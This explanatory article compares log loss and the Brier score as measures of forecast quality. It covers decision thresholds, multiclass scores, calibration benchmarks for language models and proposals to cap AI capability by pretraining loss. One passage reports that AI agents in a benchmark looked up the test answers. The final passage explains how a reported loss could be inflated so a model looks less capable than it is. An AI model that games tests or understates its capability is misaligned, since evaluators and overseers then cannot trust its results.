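When the forecast is 0.001 and the event happens, only 0.9% of random thresholds fall between 0.001 and 0.01, but they account for a third of the log loss. Most samples contain few such thresholds and underestimate the loss, while an occasional draw in that range adds several hundred to the sum being averaged.

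For a perfectly calibrated model, the added variance of log loss is at most 1 per case, because events with a forecast of 0.001 happen only once in a thousand cases. Confident errors can make this variance larger. Plaud and colleagues simulated models that ranged from calibrated to extremely overconfident, and uniform sampling became much less efficient for log loss as confident errors became more common. The added variance of the Brier score stayed well below 1/3.

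They recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1, from a Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution. By their formula, this cuts the added variance in the last row of the table from 951 to about 141. The method remained stable across their simulations, although uniform sampling did well for mildly overconfident models.

An evaluator who can see the probabilities avoids this problem, because −ln p is the exact sum of the losses at all thresholds. The result matters more for someone who learns about a model only through decisions, such as a hospital that records what its clinics did at their own thresholds. The hospital would need a large number of decisions at extreme thresholds to estimate a cross-entropy, but far fewer to estimate a Brier score.

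### Rankings of real forecasters

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, tested whether the choice of score matters in practice. They ranked ten members of the public who had all given probabilities for the same 21 yes-or-no questions on a website for forecasting world events.

The rankings by Brier score and log loss had a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, fell from third place on the Brier score to tenth on log loss, and four others moved by four places. Seven of the ten forecasters had a worse log loss than they would have had by always saying 50%, but only two had a worse Brier score.

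With 21 questions, a few confident errors can produce such a result, and we cannot tell from these data which ranking better predicts who would do well on new questions. Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with their average forecast. The average beat just over 80% of them on both the Brier score and log loss, but only 53% on a score that put most of its weight on low thresholds, with a centre near 10%. Moving the weight towards one end therefore changed the result more than replacing the Brier score with log loss. They found that, among scores with the same centre, rankings differed little when that centre was between 20% and 80%, and more when it was closer to 0% or 100%.

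Bickel (2007) concludes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that log loss ranks forecasters better than the Brier score or the spherical score, another strictly proper score. According to Merkle and Steyvers, Bickel found that the three scores gave highly correlated rankings overall, but that some individuals' ranks differed by many places from one score to another, especially when questions had more than two possible answers.

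*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) uses a simulation to compare a prediction method called AINET with several others, including random forests, which average many decision trees. Log loss and the Brier score led to largely the same conclusions about which method was better, even though random forests often gave extreme probabilities, which in some settings made the error bars much larger for log loss than for the Brier score. The simulation did not count how often each score favored the method with lower decision costs for users.

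### Evidence that would settle the choice

To choose between log loss and the Brier score for a given use, an evaluator first needs a list of the decisions that people will base on the forecasts, with each decision's threshold, how often it arises and the combined cost of its two possible errors. A decision's weight is its frequency multiplied by that combined cost. Log loss is the better approximation if the weights rise steeply towards low thresholds, as they do when a low-cost action prevents harms of very different sizes, and the Brier score is better if the weights are roughly flat.

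The evaluator can then check whether the candidate models make any extreme forecasts. If none of them forecasts a risk below 1% or above 99%, users with thresholds outside that range cannot affect the ranking, and the dispute is only about the weights on thresholds within it. If some do, the evaluator should ask whether anyone would act differently on a risk of 0.01% than on one of 0.1%. If nobody would, clipping forecasts at 0.1% removes no distinction that users act on.

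An evaluator can test whether log loss or the Brier score is better at picking the model with lower decision costs from a limited sample. The evaluator takes a large set of past cases and holds most of them in reserve. They then repeatedly draw small samples from the rest, choose a model by each score, and calculate the decision cost of each choice on the reserved cases at the listed thresholds. The better score is the one whose choices have the lower average cost. For a threshold of 0.1%, the reserve needs tens of thousands of cases, and a hospital with fewer must rely on its judgement of the stakes.

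## Which decisions are covered when there are many classes?

With two classes, an evaluator can describe every decision based on a forecast with a threshold and a weight. With more classes, Brummer's integral covers every point of the simplex, but each point represents a user who picks one class and loses the same amount whichever wrong class they pick. Many users make other kinds of decisions.

### Counting the costs

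With K classes and K possible answers, a cost table has K² entries. Subtracting the cost of the right answer for each class leaves K(K − 1) error costs. Brummer's family has only K − 1 free parameters, because the components of the vector a add up to 1.

| Classes | Free numbers in Brummer's family | Error costs in a full table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 |

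Doubling every cost changes no decision, so one of the costs in the last column only sets the scale. With two classes, this leaves one cost ratio, which the family's single number covers. The family covers two of the five ratios left with three classes. Allowing other actions, such as abstaining, adds more costs.

Suppose most Czech callers to a third call centre, Central, also speak German, so passing a Czech caller to the German-speaking operator costs only 0.2, while every other error costs 1. If the forecast is 36% Spanish, 24% German and 40% Czech, the expected costs are 0.64 for the Spanish speaker, 0.44 for the German speaker and 0.60 for the Czech speaker. Central chooses the German speaker, although German is the least probable language.

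No point a describes Central. On a forecast of 60% Spanish, 40% German and 0% Czech, Central chooses the Spanish speaker, but on the earlier forecast it prefers the German speaker. Spanish is 1.5 times as probable as German in both forecasts. A user in Brummer's family compares two classes only by the ratio of their probabilities, and so would rank Spanish and German the same way in both.

Two forecasts can therefore have the same log loss but different costs for Central. If the caller speaks Czech, the forecasts (0.36, 0.24, 0.40) and (0.59, 0.01, 0.40) both have a log loss of 0.92. Central's cost is 0.2 with the first forecast and 1 with the second, because the second leads Central to choose the Spanish speaker. A low excess log loss still limits Central's average excess cost, because the square-root bound holds for any bounded cost table, but the integral's average does not include Central's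 costs.

### Why two classes are special

With two classes, the integral over thresholds also covers users with more than two actions. Consider a doctor who can operate, send the patient home or order a further test. A wrong decision costs 1 and the test costs 0.2, so the doctor orders the test when the probability of disease is between 20% and 80%. The doctor's cost always equals the combined cost of two users with thresholds of 20% and 80%. If the forecast is 50% and the patient is ill, the 80% user misses the disease, which costs 0.2. If the patient is healthy, the 20% user raises a false alarm, which also costs 0.2. If the forecast is 90% and the patient is healthy, both users raise false alarms, at a total cost of 1.

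With three classes, only some users can be split into yes-or-no users in this way. Suppose a call centre loses 1 if it chooses an operator who speaks the wrong language, but can hire an interpreter who speaks all three languages for 0.3. It hires the interpreter whenever every language has a probability below 70%. Its costs equal the combined costs of three users who each make a yes-or-no decision about a different language, with a threshold of 70%.

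If the interpreter costs 0.6, the centre uses the interpreter only when every language has a probability below 40%. Three yes-or-no users with thresholds of 40% no longer match the centre's decision, because two languages can both exceed 40% and the centre must still pick one operator.

The graph of minimum expected cost shows why no other set of users matches this centre either. With two classes, the graph lies above a line and bends only at isolated points, so we can separate the bends, each of which corresponds to a threshold user. With three classes, the graph lies above a triangle and bends along creases. Where three creases meet, the sharpness of one determines the sharpness of the other two, because otherwise the flat pieces would not fit together. If such junctions connect all the creases into one network, we cannot split the user's costs into those of two different users. East and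 West have one junction each, and the centre with the expensive interpreter has three.

These networks can be arbitrarily complicated. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Vernet, Williamson and Reid, 2011) uses this fact to prove that the integral over thresholds has no simple counterpart for more than two classes. A proper loss is extremal if it is not a mixture of different proper losses. With two classes, the extremal losses are the threshold losses, each described by one number. With three or more, extremal losses can approximate any proper loss as closely as we like. A single user with enough actions could therefore have costs very close to the three-class Brier score, and no short list of parameters can describe all the indivisible users.

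The theorem concerns the set of all proper losses, so it does not contradict Brummer's result about one of them. Log loss and the three-class Brier score each have their own simple family of decisions, but no single simple family works for all proper losses.

Brummer's family is still large enough to test whether a score is strictly proper. Vernet and colleagues prove that a continuous loss is strictly proper exactly when it penalises every forecast that would lead some user in the family to a worse answer than the true probabilities would. They also show how to build scores for many classes by adding up two-class scores, one chosen for each pair of classes. In *Composite Multiclass Losses*, a longer journal version, Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016) conjecture that people rarely derive a loss from their own costs because they lack a workable way to describe the options.

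### Other decisions behind log loss

Log loss determines its weight function when there are two classes, but with more classes, very different populations of users can produce the same log loss. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) derives log loss from two kinds of decision outside Brummer's family.

In one approach, a user makes a separate decision for each of the K classes. For example, a call centre could put several operators on the line at once, paying c for each, and lose 1 if none of them speaks the caller's language. The centre should add an operator whenever the probability of that operator's language exceeds c. The cost c then varies between 0 and 1 with a weight of 1/c, separately for each language.

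For a language j that the caller does not speak, the cost is the integral of c × 1/c from 0 to q_j, which is q_j. For the language i that the caller does speak, the centre pays c when c is below q_i and 1 when it is above. The first part integrates to q_i and the second to −ln q_i. Adding up all the languages gives

q_1 + … + q_K − ln q_i = 1 − ln q_i

The extra 1 is what a centre with perfect foresight would pay for the right operator. Subtracting it, as in the threshold losses, leaves exactly the log loss.

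This also explains the two-class weight. A question about the second class with threshold 1 − c is the same as a question about the first class with threshold c, so the total weight on c is 1/c + 1/(1 − c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). With two classes, the separate decisions are the threshold decisions already described, but with three or more they differ from the decisions of East and West.

The other derivation uses a search in a fixed order. The user considers one class at a time and decides whether to act on it, using its probability among the classes that remain. Each step is a two-class decision, with the usual threshold losses and the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). Suppose the forecast is 50% Spanish, 30% German and 20% Czech, and the caller speaks Czech. If the user considers Spanish first, that step contributes −ln 0.5 = 0.693. German then has a probability of 60% among the remaining languages and contributes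 −ln 0.4 = 0.916. Czech is now certain and contributes nothing. The total is 1.609, which is −ln 0.2, and any other order gives the same total.

| Decision | What varies between users | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Name one class | The cost of an error on each class | Uniform over the simplex |
| Act or not on each class separately | The cost of acting, c | 1/c for each class |
| Act or not on each class in a fixed order | The threshold c at each step | 1/(c(1 − c)) at each step |

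The fixed-order reading is fragile. If the weight is α/c + β/(1 − c) with α ≠ β, each wrong step leaves a term (α − β)h, where h is the probability of the class under consideration, so the score depends on the order. The reading also requires users to keep the same order even when some classes cost more to examine than others.

Flores and colleagues argue from their two derivations that log loss suits neither real diagnosis nor other searches, because it depends only on the probability of the true class. This is true of the formula, but the derivations do not show that log loss represents unrealistic decisions in general. Averaging the costs of Brummer's users also gives log loss, even though each user's decisions depend on how a forecast divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

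### A score for people who search

Diagnosis often proceeds one test at a time, and some test orders are better than others. The alternative score starts from a problem the economist Weitzman analysed in 1979, in which someone opens boxes one by one. Suppose a call centre passes a caller from operator to operator until one speaks the right language, and trying operator k takes time c_k.

Trying language k before language j has an expected cost of c_k + (1 − q_k)c_j, and the reverse order has an expected cost of c_j + (1 − q_j)c_k. Trying k first is better when q_k/c_k is larger than q_j/c_j, so the centre should try languages in decreasing order of this ratio. When the caller speaks language i, the waste is the total cost of trying the languages with higher ratios than i.

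To get a score, Flores and colleagues draw each cost independently and evenly between 0 and 1 and average the waste. The result adds up one term for each wrong class j, which depends only on the ratio r = q_i/q_j:

- 3 − 2r if r is at most 1, when the wrong class is at least as probable as the true one
- 1/r² if r is above 1

Pandora's Regret is the sum of these terms divided by 3(K − 1). It is strictly proper, because a forecast that gets any ratio wrong leads to a worse search order for some costs. Unlike log loss, it never exceeds 1, because a searcher always finds the right class eventually and even the worst forecast adds only a limited search cost.

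For a Czech caller, the forecasts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) have the same log loss of 1.609. The first has a Pandora's Regret of 0.667 because it gives both wrong languages a higher probability than Czech, while the second has a regret of 0.417 because it gives only Spanish a higher probability. With three classes, these regret values are also the average waste.

The paper tests the score on 597 pretrained image models from a public library. For each model, the researchers trained only a final layer with cross-entropy on two sets of medical images: skin lesions in seven classes and retinal scans in four. They assigned each condition a cost based on US medical fees. For example, following up a suspected melanoma costs $383.77, and following up a harmless mole costs $75.15. A simulated doctor tested for the conditions in the best order given each model's forecasts, and the researchers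 ranked the models by total cost.

The table compares this ranking with those from three metrics, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Condition | Images | Pandora's Regret | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fees | Skin | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| | Retina | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Costs drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | Skin | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
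| | Retina | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Confidence distorted at random | Skin | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| | Retina | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Only wrong classes distorted | Skin | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| | Retina | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

With realistic fees and undistorted models, the advantage of Pandora's Regret over log loss is 0.02 on both datasets. On the skin images, Pandora's Regret ranks 93% of pairs of models in the same order as their search costs, compared with 92% for log loss. The confidence intervals exclude zero, so the advantage is probably real, but few developers would notice it. The large gaps appear when the researchers distort the forecasts. In the last condition, they change only how the probability is divided among the wrong classes, which by definition has no effect on log loss.

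The simulation also assumes, as the score does, that each test settles one condition and that the doctor tests until the true condition is found. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one biopsy may settle several conditions at once. The experiment supports the score for searches that test one condition at a time, and it shows that log loss is a reasonable substitute unless models differ mainly in how they rank the wrong classes.

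### Next tokens and answers

Language models have far more classes than any of these examples. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it, and their cross-entropy is the average log loss of these predictions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Brummer's family has 99,999 free numbers, and a full table has about ten billion error costs. The integral would average over users who have to name the next token. A phone keyboard makes that decision when it suggests words, but people who ask a model questions do not.

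The log losses of a text's tokens add up to the log loss of the whole text, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The integral therefore also covers users who must name an entire text word for word. But an answer can have many wordings. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 30%, "It is Canberra" 30% and "Sydney" 40%. If the recorded text is "Canberra", the log loss is 1.20. The model gave the right answer a total probability of 60%, which has a log loss of only 0.51.

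Merging all the wordings of an answer cannot raise the KL divergence, so the square-root bound also holds for decisions about answers. But the bound becomes useless over long texts. If a model's KL divergence is 0.01 per token, it reaches 0.5 after 50 tokens, and the bound then equals the full range of the user's costs.

A model that writes long texts also has to continue from its own earlier tokens instead of human ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect in 19 models from four families by comparing each model's log loss on human text with its average log loss on its own output. The two should match if the model's uncertainty is right. Log loss on human text stayed roughly constant from token to token, but log loss on the models' own output rose as the output grew longer. On stories and encyclopedia articles, the mismatch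 was about as bad in large models as in small ones, while on code the larger models did moderately better.

They also found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowers the uncertainty of the output but raises the cross-entropy on human text. If users prefer the tuned model, ranking the two models by cross-entropy contradicts their preference.

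### Confidence in an answer

An evaluator can ask a yes-or-no question about each answer, such as whether it is correct, instead of scoring tokens. The forecast is then a single probability, so the integral over thresholds applies in full.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, do this with a measure they call the Behavioral Alignment Score. A model gives an answer and a confidence s. A user with threshold t accepts the answer if s is at least t and otherwise abstains. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and abstaining is worth 0. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives

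- s if the answer is correct
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A correct answer given with 99% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 3.62. Stating the true probability of being correct gives the best expected score.

On the scale where the two error costs add up to 1, BAS equals the model's accuracy minus a proper loss with weight 1/(1 − c). Log loss has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is the sum of 1/c and 1/(1 − c). BAS therefore keeps the term that emphasises users who demand high confidence and drops the term that emphasises users who will act on a small chance. Log loss and the Brier score can both be derived from decisions by integrating over thresholds, although Wu and colleagues list them as having no such derivation.

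They tested twelve language models, which are older than today's leading ones, on three sets of questions. On multiple-choice medical questions, every model had a positive score, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, every model had a negative score, from −0.48 to −3.86, which means that users would have done better, on average over thresholds, to ignore the models.

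Two models with almost the same accuracy and calibration error had very different scores on SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 was right 19.4% of the time and scored −2.97, while Mistral's medium model was right 20.2% of the time and scored −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. Across all models and datasets, however, BAS and log loss were highly correlated because overconfidence dominated both, so the choice between them hardly matters for models like these.

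Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibrating its stated confidence using separate questions raised the score to 0.024. A model that always stated its 19.4% accuracy as its confidence would score about 0.020, so even after recalibration Llama's confidence contained very little information about which answers were correct.

### Tasks with known probabilities

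Recalibration reveals only part of a model's KL divergence, because nobody knows the true probabilities of real events. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented events. It has three simulated worlds, in which models predict whether reviewers accept a paper, whether a company defaults on its debt, and whether an AI worker has leaked a secret letter. Hidden factors determine each outcome by a fixed rule. The model reads a memo that reveals some of these factors, and the exact probability of the outcome can be calculated from the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo.

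In the leak world, a worker files a report under a random identifier of 16 letters. Half of all workers overwrite the letter at a certain position with the secret letter. The memo only narrows the secret to m possible letters. If the letter at that position is one of them, it had a 1/m chance of appearing in an overwritten identifier and a 1/26 chance in an untouched one. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/m)/(1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m), or 87% when m is 4.

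An evaluator who knows the probabilities can calculate KL divergence directly, without outcomes. In one comparison, models read up to 50 example memos with outcomes before forecasting new cases. On the paper-review task, the KL divergence of Jev, a model designed to output probabilities for decisions, fell from 0.248 to 0.203 as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50. GPT-5.6 Luna's KL divergence rose from 0.199 to 0.411 over the same range. Luna is a general language model.

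When the probabilities are known, an evaluator can calculate the excess cost at every threshold as well as KL, which gives each user more information. Dai and colleagues in effect do this for a threshold of one half when they compare a model's expected accuracy with the best possible accuracy, because the gap between the two is twice the excess cost at that threshold.

Knowing the true probabilities also makes it possible to detect cheating. Some AI agents with access to the test answers looked them up and predicted every outcome correctly, which no honest forecaster could expect to do. When the same predictions were scored against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy fell below the best possible level.

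All three tasks have two possible outcomes, so the results do not show how well a model divides probability among many classes.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is the cross-entropy of its models over tokens before any further training. This gave cross-entropy over tokens a use unrelated to users' decisions. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. A cross-entropy of 0.9 is a perplexity of 2.46, the same as for guessing among 2.46 equally likely tokens.

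Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. The companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

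Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his own company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists two more objections. Companies can shift the number through the way they set up training or format the test, and a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary includes these figures:

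| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o1 and o3 on this index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their index values are 130, 133 and 140.

Neither the proposal nor the reply relies on the integral over users. A measure used to set limits has to track what models can do, and the average cost to people who guess the next token need not do that. The integral and the theory of proper scores are relevant to two narrower points in the dispute.

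Part of cross-entropy depends only on the text, and no model can avoid it. When one company tests successive models on the same text, any fall in loss is therefore a fall in KL divergence. But each company measures loss on its own code, so the unavoidable part differs between companies and their loss levels are not comparable. According to oaoage, Anthropic accepts comparisons of the slopes. The slopes also depend on the text, because an improvement in prediction may be larger on one company's code than on another's.

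Strict propriety ensures that distorting the probabilities cannot lower the expected loss, but a company that wants to stay under a capability limit could manipulate the score by raising the loss. Suppose a model correctly assigns an event a probability of 90%. Its expected log loss is 0.325 if it reports 90% and 0.441 if it reports 70%. Anyone who knows how the probabilities were distorted can recover the original forecast, so the model would look less capable without being so.
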